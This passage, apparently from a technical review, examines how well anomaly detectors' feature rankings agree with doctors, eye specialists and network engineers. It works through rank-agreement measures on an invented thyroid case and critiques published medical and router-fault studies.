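The scores that Rongali's five physicians gave the single patient's features had an average pairwise correlation of 0.71, with individual pairs ranging from 0.49 to 0.88. One physician gave a score of 2 to both encephalopathy (a disorder of brain function) and lactulose enemas (a treatment for encephalopathy caused by liver failure), while all the others gave both at least 4. Leaving this physician out raised the best model's average correlation with the physicians from 0.58 to 0.68, so with panels this small, one person can change the result as much as a better model would.

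In *Quantitative and Qualitative Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*, Singh, Balaji and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network on 84,000 cross-sectional scans of the retina to recognise three diseases. They then applied 13 attribution methods to 20 scans of each disease to produce heatmaps, which colour the parts of a scan that influenced the network's diagnosis. Fourteen eye specialists (ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists) rated each heatmap from 0 (no relevance) to 5 (fully relevant).

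The ratings of most pairs of specialists had a correlation of around 0.5. The highest correlation was 0.76, and two pairs had slightly negative correlations. Both pairs included the same optometrist, who had relatively little experience with this type of scan and whose ratings correlated less with everyone else's. Singh and colleagues concluded that background and training affected the ratings.

Even 0.5 may overstate how far the specialists agreed about individual scans, because the correlations cover all the methods together. Median ratings ranged from 1.71 for a crude method that covers up patches of the scan to 3.85 for Deep Taylor. If two specialists both disliked the crude method and liked Deep Taylor, their ratings would correlate positively even if they disagreed about which scans each method had explained well.

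The specialists were also rating explanations, not ranking features, so the figure of 0.5 does not limit how well a feature ranking could match an expert's. Judging whether a finished heatmap looks right is a different task from saying in advance where to look. Singh and colleagues point out that guided backpropagation, the second most popular method, tends to trace edges in an image instead of revealing how the network reached its decision.

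In *Clinician-Centered Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI Heatmaps in OCT-Based Retinal Disease Classification* (Maliagkani, Georgalas and colleagues, 2026), 21 ophthalmologists rated three kinds of heatmap on ten scans. Their agreement on the order of the three methods, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ignoring ties, this corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of about 0.31 between pairs of raters. The paper states that the ratings reflect clinical plausibility, not the model's reasoning.

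Other panels have agreed much better or hardly at all. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) had ten clinicians rate four kinds of explanation and reported a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) had four specialists with at least ten years' experience compare pairs of explanations for 50 episodes of care. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.04 on the quality of the reasoning, 0.18 on usefulness for action and −0.06 on faithfulness. The faithfulness figure may understate their agreement, because 42 of the 50 majority verdicts fell into the same category. Kappa is often low when nearly all answers are the same, since raters would then often agree by chance. The study relied on the majority verdicts, which can be informative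 even when individual verdicts are not.

### Measuring agreement on the thyroid patient

Most comparisons use the order of the features and ignore the size of the attributions. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 24 said that importance values from different attribution methods were not directly comparable. Expert ratings are at least as hard to compare with attributions, since a physician's rating of 4 out of 5 and a Shapley value have no common unit.

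For the thyroid patient, the expert's order is TSH, free T4, cholesterol, heart rate, age, calibration. The detector puts calibration first and keeps the rest in the expert's order. A second invented detector helps show what each measure picks up. Its order is TSH, free T4, calibration, age, cholesterol, heart rate, so it matches the expert on the two most important features but puts the other four in different positions.

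**Top-k overlap** is the share of features that two top-k lists have in common. The first detector's top three are calibration, TSH and free T4, and the expert's are TSH, free T4 and cholesterol, so the overlap is 2/3. A random ordering of n features would give an average overlap of k/n, which is 0.5 here. A stricter version used by Krishna and colleagues counts only features in the same position in both lists. The first detector scores 0 on it because calibration pushes every other feature down one place.

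**Spearman's correlation** uses the difference d between a feature's two ranks:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)].

Five features differ by one place and calibration differs by five, so Σd² = 5 + 25 = 30 and ρ = 1 − 180/210 = 0.14. The formula is valid only when there are no ties. Ties are common when experts use a five-point scale, and researchers then have to give tied features their average rank and calculate an ordinary correlation between the ranks.

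**Kendall's correlation** (τ) is the number of feature pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Six features make 15 pairs. The first detector reverses only the five that involve calibration, so τ = (10 − 5)/15 = 0.33. Some studies instead report the share of pairs in the same order, which is 10/15 = 0.67. This looks much better than 0.33 but is the same result, because chance is 0.5 on that scale and 0 on Kendall's.

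**Weighted rank correlation** makes mistakes near the top count for more. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) reviews several weighted versions of both Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, so a study needs to state which one it uses. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) favours a version of Kendall's that weights each feature by 1 divided by its rank and each pair by the sum of its two feature weights. Multiplying the weights instead would make a swap between the first and last features almost irrelevant. The first detector ranks calibration first and age last, so their pair has a weight of 1 + 1/6 = 1.17 with addition and 0.17 with multiplication. With added weights, the correlation is −0.05 if the weights are based on the detector's ranks and 0.49 if they are based on the expert's, because calibration is at the top of one list and the bottom of the other. The average of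 the two correlations is 0.22.

**nDCG** suits experts who flag relevant features without ordering them. A relevant feature in position i earns 1/log₂(i + 1) points, and the total is divided by the highest possible total. The first detector ranks TSH and free T4 second and third, so if those are the relevant features, its score is (0.63 + 0.50)/(1 + 0.63) = 0.69. If the expert grades the features instead of just flagging them, each feature's points can be multiplied by its grade.

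**Reading effort**, which Navarro and colleagues use alongside nDCG, is the position of the last relevant feature, or how far down the list an expert must read to see every relevant feature. Here it is 3, and the best possible value is 2.

Another measure for flags pairs every relevant feature with every irrelevant one and gives the share of pairs in which the relevant feature ranks higher. This is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is also common for marked regions of images, where the features are pixels. For the first detector, the AUC is 6 out of 8, or 0.75.

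| Measure | First detector | Second detector | Average for random orders | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-3 overlap | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Same position in top 3 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Spearman | 0.14 | 0.49 | 0 | 1 |
| Kendall | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted Kendall (average) | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0 | 1 |
| nDCG | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Reading effort | 3 | 2 | 4.7 | 2 |

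The two detectors have the same top-3 overlap and the same Kendall's correlation, although a doctor would probably much prefer the second. One artefact causes every shortfall in the first detector's column. Top-3 overlap makes this look like a minor fault, because only one feature out of three is wrong. It looks severe under Spearman's correlation, which squares differences in rank, so the artefact's five-place error accounts for 25 of the 30 points of disagreement.

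How much the artefact matters depends on how the list is used. A doctor reading down it loses a few seconds, as the reading effort suggests. For a hospital checking whether the detector relies on artefacts, the problem is serious, but the hospital would have to inspect the list to find it because none of these numbers identifies the feature responsible.

An nDCG of 0.69 is barely above chance for the six features, since shuffling them would give 0.68 on average. The chance level depends on the length of the list and the number of relevant features, so nDCG values from different data sets are not directly comparable. With two relevant features among 100, the chance level falls to about 0.26. If a third of the features are relevant, as in the thyroid example, it rises as the list gets longer, reaching about 0.78 for 600 features. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013)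 examines how the measure behaves as lists grow. The easiest safeguard is to score some random orders on the same data. Navarro and colleagues included random and alphabetical orders for comparison.

An above-average agreement score can still be luck when there are few features. Of the 720 possible orders of six features, 169 (23%) have a Kendall correlation of at least 0.33 with the expert's order, so one patient with six features can't provide much evidence either way. Researchers need many cases, or many features, to distinguish modest agreement from chance.

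### Revealing features one at a time

All these measures compare two lists, but an expert who investigates an alarm wants to reach a decision. In *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection*, Siddiqui, Fern and colleagues (2015) proposed judging a ranking by how soon it lets an analyst decide. The analyst sees the top feature first, then adds the next ones in order until confident that the case is a real anomaly. The number of features needed is called the minimum feature prefix, and lower is better. If a doctor would diagnose the thyroid patient from TSH and free T4 together, the minimum feature prefix is 3 for the first detector's list and 2 for the second's. Reading effort is similar, but it depends on which features someone has flagged rather than on when the analyst becomes confident.

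Siddiqui and colleagues tested two main ways of ordering features for detectors that estimate a probability density. Marginal methods start with the feature whose value is least probable on its own. The sequential version then adds, at each step, the feature that makes the combination least probable, while the independent version sorts the features by their separate densities. Dropout methods instead order features by how much more normal the case would look without each one.

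Testing these orders on thousands of cases would take more analysts' time than any team could get, so Siddiqui and colleagues simulated the analyst. They made more than 10,000 test problems from seven ordinary labelled data sets by treating some classes as anomalies. For each data set, they used the labels to train a separate random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) for every possible subset of features, so a data set with eight features needed 255 forests. As features are revealed, the forest for those features estimates the probability that the case is normal, and the simulated analyst declares an anomaly when this probability falls to a threshold. The results are averages over thresholds of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

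All the methods needed fewer features than a random order, often far fewer. The marginal methods were significantly better than dropout on four of the seven data sets and never significantly worse. Sequential and independent versions performed almost equally well, possibly because about one ideally chosen feature would have convinced the simulated analyst on most of the data sets. Such a test therefore reveals little about cases like the thyroid patient's, where doctors read two results together.

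On three data sets, even the best method needed clearly more features than the ideal choice. To find out why, Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the detector's densities with the simulated analyst's own probabilities and reran the methods. The sequential marginal method then came very close to the ideal on all but one data set. Most of the gap therefore came from a mismatch between what the detector scored as unusual and what the analyst found suspicious, rather than from how the methods ordered features. Repeating this experiment with a human expert would require knowing how suspicious the expert would be after seeing any subset of the features.

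In a later journal version, Siddiqui and colleagues add a more thorough search for the best feature order according to the detector's densities. On two data sets, the search found better orders by that standard, but the simulated analyst needed more features than with the simple sequential method. They suggest the likely reason is the same mismatch between the detector's and the analyst's criteria for an anomaly.

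The simulated analyst's judgement is limited by its training data. In the invented factory where all forty cracked bearings were recorded on one test rig, a forest trained on those labels could learn to recognise the rig's microphone. Its confidence would then rise as soon as that feature was revealed, and a ranking that put the artefact first would get an excellent score. An engineer would question whether the microphone had anything to do with cracks. This is a serious limitation for anyone using expert judgement to catch detectors that are right for the wrong reasons.

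The forest's answer depends only on which features it has, not on their order, whereas a person may fix on the first feature and discount the rest. The method also assumes that effort increases with the number of features, but one obscure measurement can take longer to interpret than five familiar ones. The tests covered only real anomalies, although analysts also have to dismiss false alarms, and Siddiqui and colleagues did not expect a sequence of suspicious features to make that any faster. They left trials with human analysts to future work, partly because experts with time to take part are hard to find.

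## What have comparisons with medical practice found?

Most studies that rank an anomaly detector's features on patient data never ask a doctor to rank them as well. When the detector's ranking matches medical judgement, the strength of that evidence depends on where the judgement came from. The best evidence comes from experts who rate the features without seeing the model's ranking. Clinicians who see the ranking before commenting provide weaker evidence, because they may find good reasons for a ranking they would never have produced. The evidence is weakest when a study's authors search the literature for support themselves, since a motivated reader can find a paper linking almost any biomarker to a common disease.

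A brief search found no studies from 2025 or 2026 in which clinicians independently ranked an unsupervised detector's features, but it was too limited to show that none exist. The best design to copy comes from a 2022 study whose model was not an anomaly detector.

### Physicians who rated the features themselves

*Evaluation of the Need for Intensive Care in Children With Pneumonia* used records of 8,464 admissions to National Taiwan University Hospital. In 1,166 of these, the child went to intensive care or died within 24 hours. The researchers trained a supervised model, a random forest, on these outcomes. It learned what distinguished these children from the others, whereas an anomaly detector would have learned what was unusual. The model separated the two groups very well, with an AUC of 0.987, and the researchers used SHAP to produce its global feature ranking.

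The expert ranking came from the average ratings of three specialists in children's infectious diseases, with 5, 10 and more than 20 years' experience. This method is worth copying and would work just as well with an isolation forest. Because the ratings came from clinical judgement, they could disagree with the model's ranking. The paper does not state whether the specialists had already seen the SHAP ranking, and a repeat of the study should ensure that they have not.

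The model and the physicians ranked the features very differently. The model's top five features were lowest pulse rate, peak body temperature, age, lowest diastolic blood pressure and cardiovascular disease. The physicians' top five were immunodeficiency, lowest oxygen saturation, solid tumours, respiratory disease and cardiovascular disease. Only three features appeared in both top tens: cardiovascular disease, neuropsychological disease and lowest systolic blood pressure.

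The paper presents these three shared features as evidence that the model's reasoning makes clinical sense. But the model used up to 41 features, and two top tens drawn at random from 41 would share 2.4 features on average, and three or more about 46% of the time. By this measure, the model and the physicians agreed little more than would be expected by chance.

In one disagreement that the researchers discuss in detail, physicians considered immunodeficiency and solid tumours high-risk, while the model gave both very little importance. A possible reason is that hospitals treat these children proactively, which makes an early transfer to intensive care less likely. If so, the physicians judged the danger correctly, and the model's ranking reflected the effect of hospital treatment. This matters for a triage tool, because staff could take a low score to mean that a child with a weak immune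 system needs less attention. The rarity of these conditions may also have contributed to their low ranking, as Rongali and colleagues suggested for their intensive-care data.

The model's top two features, lowest pulse and peak temperature, may also partly reflect the length of each child's record. The records covered the first 24 hours in hospital but stopped when a child moved to intensive care, so a child transferred after two hours would have fewer readings than one who stayed on the ward all day. With fewer readings, the lowest pulse tends to be higher and the peak temperature lower. The intensive-care group differed from the others in both ways. Its median lowest pulse was 136 beats per minute, compared with 104 in the others, and its median peak temperature was 37.6 °C, compared with 38.4 °C. Severe illness and younger age also raise the pulse, so this does not prove that the model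 was partly measuring record length. However, neither feature was in the physicians' top ten, and recalculating both from the first two hours only would be an easy check.

### Clinicians who saw the ranking afterwards

Nawaz, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient interpretable framework*, tried to detect low birth weight from information available in the first three months of pregnancy. Their data covered 3,509 pregnancies in Al Ain, United Arab Emirates, with 22 features for each. Of the babies, 410 weighed less than 2,500 grams, including 45 below 1,500 grams and 19 below 1,000 grams. The team trained fourteen kinds of detector only on the normal cases.

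They ranked the features with a perturbation method, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean and records how much the anomaly score changes. For comparison, they also ranked the features with Local-DIFFI, applied to an isolation forest. For both methods, they averaged each feature's rank over all the low-weight cases.

Clinicians who then reviewed the results found Local-DIFFI easier to interpret clinically but did not consider the difference between its ranking and the perturbation ranking significant. Their judgement is the only evidence that the two rankings agree, because the paper reports no rank correlation or overlap. It also does not report how many clinicians took part. Charts show the average ranks, but the text does not name the top features or compare them with known risk factors such as smoking or high blood pressure, so it remains unclear whether either ranking matches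 medical knowledge.

Even close agreement between the two methods might mean little. Nawaz and colleagues describe Local-DIFFI as the change in a case's path length when a feature is replaced with, for example, its mean. The method Carletti and colleagues proposed changes no values and instead credits the features along the path. If Nawaz and colleagues calculated Local-DIFFI as they describe it, both of their rankings come from almost the same operation.

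The paper also misinterprets the direction of a change. It subtracts the new score from the original one and takes a positive result to mean that the feature made the case look more normal. But the paper defines the score as rising with abnormality, so a positive result means that the feature made the case look more abnormal. In the thyroid example, calibration had clearly made the patient look more abnormal, and its difference would be +16. The ranking uses absolute differences, so this mistake would not change the order, but it could mislead a clinician about what any feature did.

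A more basic limitation is that the detectors were barely better than chance at identifying low birth weight. The best AUC was 0.57 for babies under 2,500 grams, where 0.5 is chance. It rose to 0.65 for those under 1,500 grams and 0.72 for those under 1,000. Scores for the first group had little to do with birth weight, so there would be no reason to expect a ranking that faithfully explained them to place known risk factors at the top.

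*Evaluation of an interpretable deep-learning model for the automated plan review* directly compared the top features of two models of radiotherapy plans. It applied perturbation and SHAP to an autoencoder, and Local-DIFFI to an isolation forest. Both models had the same top five features, which suggests that the result did not depend on one model or method. This agreement does not show whether the staff who review such plans would choose the same features.

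### Diabetes risk and the authors' own reading

*Exploratory risk prediction of type II diabetes with isolation forests* (Yousef, Feng and Jelinek, 2024) studied 324 people who attended a rural screening clinic in Albury, Australia. None had diabetes at first, and 17 developed it within two to four years. The researchers applied an isolation forest to 17 features from the first visit. Fasting glucose, body mass index (BMI) and triglycerides (a type of blood fat) were traditional risk markers. The other 14 were less common markers, most related to inflammation, oxidative stress (damage from reactive oxygen molecules) or the mitochondria, which supply cells with energy.

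The team split the data ten times, trained a forest each time and combined the DIFFI scores into one global ranking. Surprisingly, glucose and triglycerides came last and BMI only tenth. The table compares some of the features in people who later developed diabetes and people who did not.

| Feature | DIFFI position (of 17) | Median, later diabetes | Median, no diabetes | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
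| Interleukin-10 (pg/mL) | Top five | 15.6 | 26.2 | 0.02 |
| 8-isoprostane (ng/mL) | Top five | 1.96 | 1.13 | 0.4 |
| Oxidised glutathione (μM) | Top five | 275 | 280 | 0.9 |
| Humanin (pg/mL) | Top five | 178 | 210 | 0.5 |
| P66Shc (pg/mL) | Top five | 47.6 | 47.0 | 0.7 |
| BMI (kg/m²) | 10 | 31.0 | 26.3 | < 0.001 |
| Fasting glucose (mmol/L) | Last two | 5.4 | 5.1 | < 0.001 |
| Triglycerides (mmol/L) | Last two | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.02 |

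Four of the top five features do not differ significantly between the groups, while all three traditional markers do. Yousef and colleagues nevertheless conclude that traditional features play a lesser role. They did not have clinicians rank the markers, and instead cite research linking each of the top five to diabetes. For example, they explain that diabetes raises oxidised glutathione, but in their data its median was slightly lower in the people who later developed the disease. Jelinek had also co-written earlier papers proposing humanin and P66Shc as markers of early changes in glucose control, so the literature was not entirely independent evidence.

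The ranking makes more sense as a description of what is unusual. A fasting glucose of 7 mmol/L or more counts as diabetes, so very high readings should have been absent from a group that started without the disease. An isolation forest would therefore have had few extreme glucose values to isolate. The prediabetic range, between 5.5 and 7 mmol/L, included 47% of those who later developed diabetes and 23% of the others. A reading in this range doubles the odds of later diabetes, but it is not unusual even among people who did not develop the disease.

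The less common markers could still have helped the forest. The significance tests mainly compare typical values, whereas a detector can respond to extreme values, high or low. The middle half of the oxidised glutathione readings ran from 216 to 370 in the people who developed diabetes and from 238 to 344 in the others. The wider spread could make the first group look anomalous even with a similar median, although quartiles are imprecise with only 17 people.

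Adding the 14 markers to the traditional three also helped the forest catch 81% of future diabetes cases, up from 57%. This suggests that the new markers were useful as a group, but it doesn't validate their ranking. It doesn't show that glucose was unimportant either, because the study did not test a forest without the traditional markers.

DIFFI may not have been explaining the diabetes cases. According to the abstract, the forest learned from the control group, and DIFFI calculates its global ranking from the training sample. If that sample contained only controls, the ranking shows which features made some people without diabetes stand out from the others. A local ranking for each of the 17 people would have been more informative, and a diabetes specialist could have compared it with that person's results.

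### Brain scans and gut bacteria

Agreement with the literature is more convincing when a disease has a well-established sign that the detector should find. Ataxia-telangiectasia is a rare inherited disease that damages the cerebellum, a part of the brain that coordinates movement. In *Personalized MRI-based characterization of subcortical anomalies in Ataxia-Telangiectasia using deep-learning*, Saini, Salazar-Vilches and colleagues (2025) used an autoencoder to look for abnormalities in 16 children with the disease. The autoencoder was trained on scans of healthy children to reconstruct 13 measurements: how freely water diffuses through seven brain regions, and how much blood flows through six of them.

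The autoencoder's diffusion errors were by far the largest in the cerebellum, where it underestimated diffusion by 553 units in grey matter and 175 in white matter. Errors in the other regions that differed significantly were at most 73. Earlier studies had also found increased diffusion in the cerebellum, and the authors take the match as reassurance that the method works. But 15 of the 16 patients had also taken part in the earlier diffusion study the authors cite, so the autoencoder largely recovered a known result from the same children. This is a useful check on the software but adds little independent evidence about the disease.

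The largest blood-flow errors were in the caudate and the pallidum, two structures deep in the brain that help control movement. This finding was new and fits the movement problems that many patients have, but the errors may have other causes. The patients were older than the healthy children, with a median age of 12.0 compared with 5.5, and their cerebellums were about half the size. The network received both age and cerebellar volume as inputs, so the patients' combinations of values were rare or absent in its training data. As Antwarg and colleagues showed with their artificial sums, an unusual input can cause an error in a different feature that is normal. Differences between data sets could also have contributed, since all the patients came from the Nottingham study, while 88 of the 110 healthy children came from a data set collected in Calgary.

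Saini and colleagues also used SHAP to find which measurements influenced the reconstruction of the others. They had included the hippocampus, which is mainly involved in memory, as a region outside the movement system, but it turned out to be influential. They call this unexpected and possibly spurious, but also mention recent research on interactions between the hippocampus and the cerebellum. The autoencoder underestimated hippocampal blood flow by more in healthy test children (1.7 units) than in patients (1.3), which is a reason to think the blood flow result is spurious. Including a region that should not matter is a good idea because it can reveal errors in the ranking.

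Reconstruction errors and SHAP values can rank the same features quite differently. Qureshi, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *DynaBiome*, trained an autoencoder on 14-day sequences of gut bacteria from patients who had received stem-cell transplants. The data set contained 8,336 stool samples. *Streptococcus*, *Enterococcus* and *Lactobacillus* had the largest reconstruction errors, while SHAP ranked *Abiotrophia* first, followed by *Bacteroides* and *Streptococcus*. *Abiotrophia* was only 14th by reconstruction error.

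The paper lists 11 types of bacteria that both methods ranked highly and calls them consensus biomarkers. Among these 11, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is only 0.28. No infectious-disease specialist ranked the bacteria, but a specialist who put *Enterococcus* near the top would seem to agree more with one ranking than with the other, even though both describe the same detector. The two methods' agreement on a type of bacteria is evidence only that the detector responds to it.

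Qureshi and colleagues did compare the anomaly score with clinical signs, but a more serious problem is that the score barely distinguished liquid stools from formed ones. A doctor would expect liquid stools to go with disturbed gut bacteria and formed stools with healthy ones, yet the score's correlations with the two were 0.30 and 0.26. Its strongest correlation was −0.52, with stools of unknown consistency, so the detector may have been responding partly to whether anyone had recorded a sample properly. This may have happened because the researchers filled in missing bacteria as zeros, and an autoencoder can easily rebuild a sequence of zeros.

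### Diagnostic criteria built into the features

Researchers can also use medical knowledge to choose features before training. In *Passive Smart Home Monitoring for Delirium-Relevant Anomaly Detection*, Mou, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for delirium, a sudden state of confusion that is hard to recognise in people who already have dementia. They used home sensor data from 13 people with dementia or mild cognitive impairment. Three of the five features were proxies for signs in a standard diagnostic checklist: agitation, poor sleep, and unpredictable movement between rooms as a sign of disorientation. The other two were an early warning score based on vital signs and a probable urinary infection, which can trigger delirium.

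For each person, researchers trained an isolation forest on ten days of data and used it to score the eleventh day. They measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values and recording how much the anomaly score changed. Room movements, sleep and the early warning score ranked highest, with large differences between individuals.

The team had already selected every ranked sign as relevant to delirium, so any ranking would have seemed to agree well with the checklist. The order of the signs might still have been informative if the data had included confirmed cases of delirium, but there were none. A second detector, based on an autoencoder, disagreed with the forest about which days were anomalous. Of the 126 days that at least one detector flagged, both flagged only 29.

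The low importance of agitation may result from the detector's design. An isolation forest cannot split on a feature that has the same value in all its training cases. If a person had no agitation for ten days and became agitated on the eleventh, the forest would have no split that could detect the change. A nurse would probably consider that change more important than anything else in the data. In this case, comparing the ranking with clinical judgement would point to a blind spot in the detector rather than a mistake in the attribution.

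### Testing a ranking on other patients

A ranking can also be tested against patient data instead of opinion. In *Cross-lineage anomaly detection of microRNA expression*, Dey, Remiszewski and colleagues (2026) looked for microRNAs that could serve as markers of sarcoma, a group of cancers of bone and soft tissue. MicroRNAs are small molecules that regulate genes. The researchers trained one isolation forest on breast, lung and bowel cancers, one on blood cancers and one on a type of brain tumour. They then scored 259 sarcomas as possible anomalies and used TreeSHAP to find the 30 microRNAs that contributed most in each forest. Eight microRNAs appeared in at least two of the three lists.

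The team then tested how well seven of these microRNAs distinguished sarcoma from normal tissue, a comparison the forests had not been trained on. They left out one other because it had too little data. The microRNA with the highest SHAP score, miR-196a, was also the best single marker, with an AUC of 0.78. The one with the lowest SHAP score, miR-337, was the worst, at 0.56, even though it was the only one on all three lists. Across the seven, the Spearman correlation between SHAP score and AUC was 0.88, but it fell to 0.61 with sarcomas from an outside group of patients. The ranking seems to have captured something real about sarcoma, although seven preselected markers is a small sample.

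Dey and colleagues tried every combination of the seven markers and chose a set of five, which achieved an AUC of 0.97 in the outside group. They left out miR-214, which had the second-highest SHAP score, because adding it brought no improvement. An expert choosing a small panel of tests might also leave out a marker that is informative alone but redundant alongside others, and a simple comparison of rankings would show this as a disagreement.

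No clinician assessed the ranking in this study. For new markers, there may be little expert opinion to compare it with, and results from other patients are then the better test. Those results can also show that an expert is wrong, which comparing rankings alone cannot do.

### Useful alerts are not the same as good reasons

In two studies from the University of Pittsburgh, doctors judged a detector's alerts about unusual treatment decisions but not the reasons for those alerts. The papers appeared online in 2026, but one study dates from 2007 and the other from around 2010.

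The earlier study, *Evidence-based Anomaly Detection in Clinical Domains* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2026), looked for unusual decisions about whether to treat pneumonia patients at home or in hospital. Three physicians reviewed 100 cases, 21 of which a simple detector had flagged, and said whether they agreed with each decision. The panel's answers marked 23 decisions as anomalous. At one threshold, the best-known version of the team's detector caught 53% of these, and half of its alerts were correct. The team estimated that about a third of alerts would be correct in ordinary use, where questionable decisions are less common.

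The later and larger study, *Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2026), used records of 4,486 heart-surgery patients to predict which tests and drugs a patient would normally receive. The system raised an alert when the actual decision was very different from the prediction. Fifteen physicians, in groups of three, reviewed 222 selected alerts, and a majority of the group judged 121 of them clinically useful. The share judged useful rose from 19% for the lowest alert scores to 72% for the highest, so more unusual decisions were more often worth questioning. Agreement within the groups was moderate at best, with kappa values between 0.32 and 0.56.

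These results are strong evidence about whether such alerts are worth a doctor's time, but they show very little about why the system raised them. One example in the paper is a patient who has taken the blood thinner heparin for six days and whose platelet count is low and falling. This may be a life-threatening reaction to the drug, and doctors would normally order a specific test for it, so an alert that the test is missing would be useful. But the system had 9,282 features available, including the time since each procedure. It might have predicted the test because patients often have it a certain number of days after valve surgery, without using the platelet count. The physicians would still have rated the alert as useful, but the system might miss the same reaction in a patient who had not had surgery.

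In the pneumonia study, the physicians based their judgements on the same list of patient attributes that the detector used. If the researchers had also asked them which attributes made a decision look wrong, they could have compared the detector's local ranking with an independent expert judgement for each of the 100 cases.

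## What have comparisons with engineers, auditors and fraud investigators found?

When a network engineer solves a router fault, the report on the case lists the measurements responsible. Unlike the pneumonia study from Pittsburgh, these reports provide an expert's reasons for every case, written down before a detector ranked the measurements.

### Router faults

*HURRA! Human readable router anomaly detection* (Navarro and Rossi, 2021) used reports on 28 router faults from 2019, each from a different internet provider. In each case, an expert had marked when the router behaved abnormally and which of its indicators were responsible. The indicators are internal counters read every minute, such as the number of packets discarded for a particular reason. The median case had 73 indicators, and experts flagged about 5% of the indicators across all cases.

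The HURRA system produces its ranking in three steps.

1. Express each indicator in standard deviations from its own mean.
2. Use an unsupervised detector to mark the anomalous minutes. Navarro and Rossi tried isolation forests and DBSCAN, a method that treats cases far from any dense cluster as anomalies.
3. Score each indicator by the difference between its average in the anomalous minutes and its average in the normal ones, ignoring the sign.

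An indicator that averages 2.5 standard deviations above its mean during the alarm and 0.1 below it at other times scores 2.6.

The third step uses only the times of the alarms, not how the detector produced them, so the result is not a feature attribution. If one counter triggered an alarm, any other counter that changed more in the same minutes would still rank above it. Agreement with the experts is therefore evidence that the alarms came at the right times and that experts care about large changes, but not that the right counters triggered the alarms.

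Agreement was as high as 0.82 nDCG, and engineers had on average about 50 fewer indicators to read than in the alphabetical list they normally use. The 0.82 seems to be an average over the cases, because one case reached 0.97. It also seems to depend on choosing the best detector and settings for each case, which is possible only with the experts' labels. Navarro and Rossi considered the improvement over alphabetical order too small to make the rankings worth using when one fixed setting was applied to all cases.

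In one case, which scored 0.97, the expert had flagged six of 39 indicators, and these ranked 1st to 4th, 7th and 8th. In another, which scored 0.74, the expert had flagged seven of 27, and these ranked 1st, 6th, 7th, 13th, 15th, 16th and 18th. That score is not far above the 0.61 that a random order of the same list would average. The three cases that scored below 0.25 had between 157 and 346 indicators, of which the expert had flagged only one or two.

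The lists were also shorter than they would be in live use. A router can export about 70,000 indicators, but the data contained only those the expert had checked while solving the case, so the ranking started from a shortlist that already reflected expert judgement.

Some disagreement arose because experts flagged the indicators they held responsible and could leave out others that were just as abnormal. In one case, a router was discarding many packets that had used up their permitted number of hops. The packets were going round in a loop, so the expert flagged the loop and not the counter for discarded packets. A ranking based on the size of the change cannot separate cause from effect, so it scores lower for putting an abnormal counter near the top.

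Navarro and colleagues later extended the test to 64 cases, ten detectors and ten ways of ordering the indicators. The table gives medians over the cases. Reading effort is the position of the last flagged indicator. xStream is a detector designed for data that arrives continuously.

| Source of the alarm times | Order of the indicators | nDCG | Reading effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's labels | Alphabetical | 0.47 | 66 |
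| Isolation forest, fixed settings | Size of change | 0.51 | 24 |
| Isolation forest, fixed settings | Size of change and past flags | 0.73 | 19 |
| xStream, fixed settings | Size of change | 0.68 | 19 |
| xStream, fixed settings | Size of change and past flags | 0.90 | 16 |
| Best detector and settings for each case | Size of change | 0.90 | 13 |
| Expert's labels | Size of change | 0.98 | 6 |

The isolation forest scored barely higher than the alphabetical list on nDCG, but it reduced the reading effort by almost two thirds. The two measures differ because nDCG gives little weight to improvements far down the list. Moving an indicator from 66th to 24th place raises its score from 0.16 to 0.22, while an indicator in first place scores 1.

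With the expert's own alarm times, the size of the change almost reproduced the expert's flags (0.98), so most of the disagreement seems to have arisen because the detectors raised alarms at the wrong times. But 0.98 overstates the agreement, because a minute counted as anomalous if the expert had marked at least one indicator as abnormal in it, and the alarm times therefore already contained information about the flags.

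Ranking by size of change also did better than four rankings taken from classifiers trained to recognise the anomalous minutes. One of these classifiers was lasso regression, which tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Navarro and colleagues think it did badly because experts may flag the whole group. Dropping redundant features would be an advantage when choosing a small panel of tests, as in the sarcoma study.

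### Learning from past flags

The rows with past flags show the effect of a further step, in which HURRA raises the scores of indicators that experts often flagged in other cases. If K is the share of those cases in which experts flagged the indicator, out of all those in which it appeared, its score s becomes

s(1 + γK),

where γ controls how much the past counts. Suppose one indicator scores 3 and no expert has ever flagged it, while another scores 2 and experts flagged it in three cases out of four. With γ = 1, the second rises to 3.5 and overtakes the first. With γ = 10, the value behind the table, it rises to 17.

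Navarro and Rossi also tried lowering an indicator's score when experts had not flagged it even though it had changed more than one they had flagged. This helped less and made the ranking worse when γ was above 2, so they recommended using only the positive adjustment.

Past flags raised the median nDCG from 0.51 to 0.73 for the isolation forest and from 0.68 to 0.90 for xStream. This is a clear improvement for an engineer with a fault to fix, since past flags help to separate causes from symptoms. But the higher scores are weaker evidence about the detector than the lower ones. Each case used only flags from other cases, so the ranking never contained the answer to the case under test, but it still reflected the habits of the engineers who supplied the answers. If they tend to overlook a useful indicator, the adjustment lowers it relative to others, which brings the ranking closer to the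 engineers' answers.

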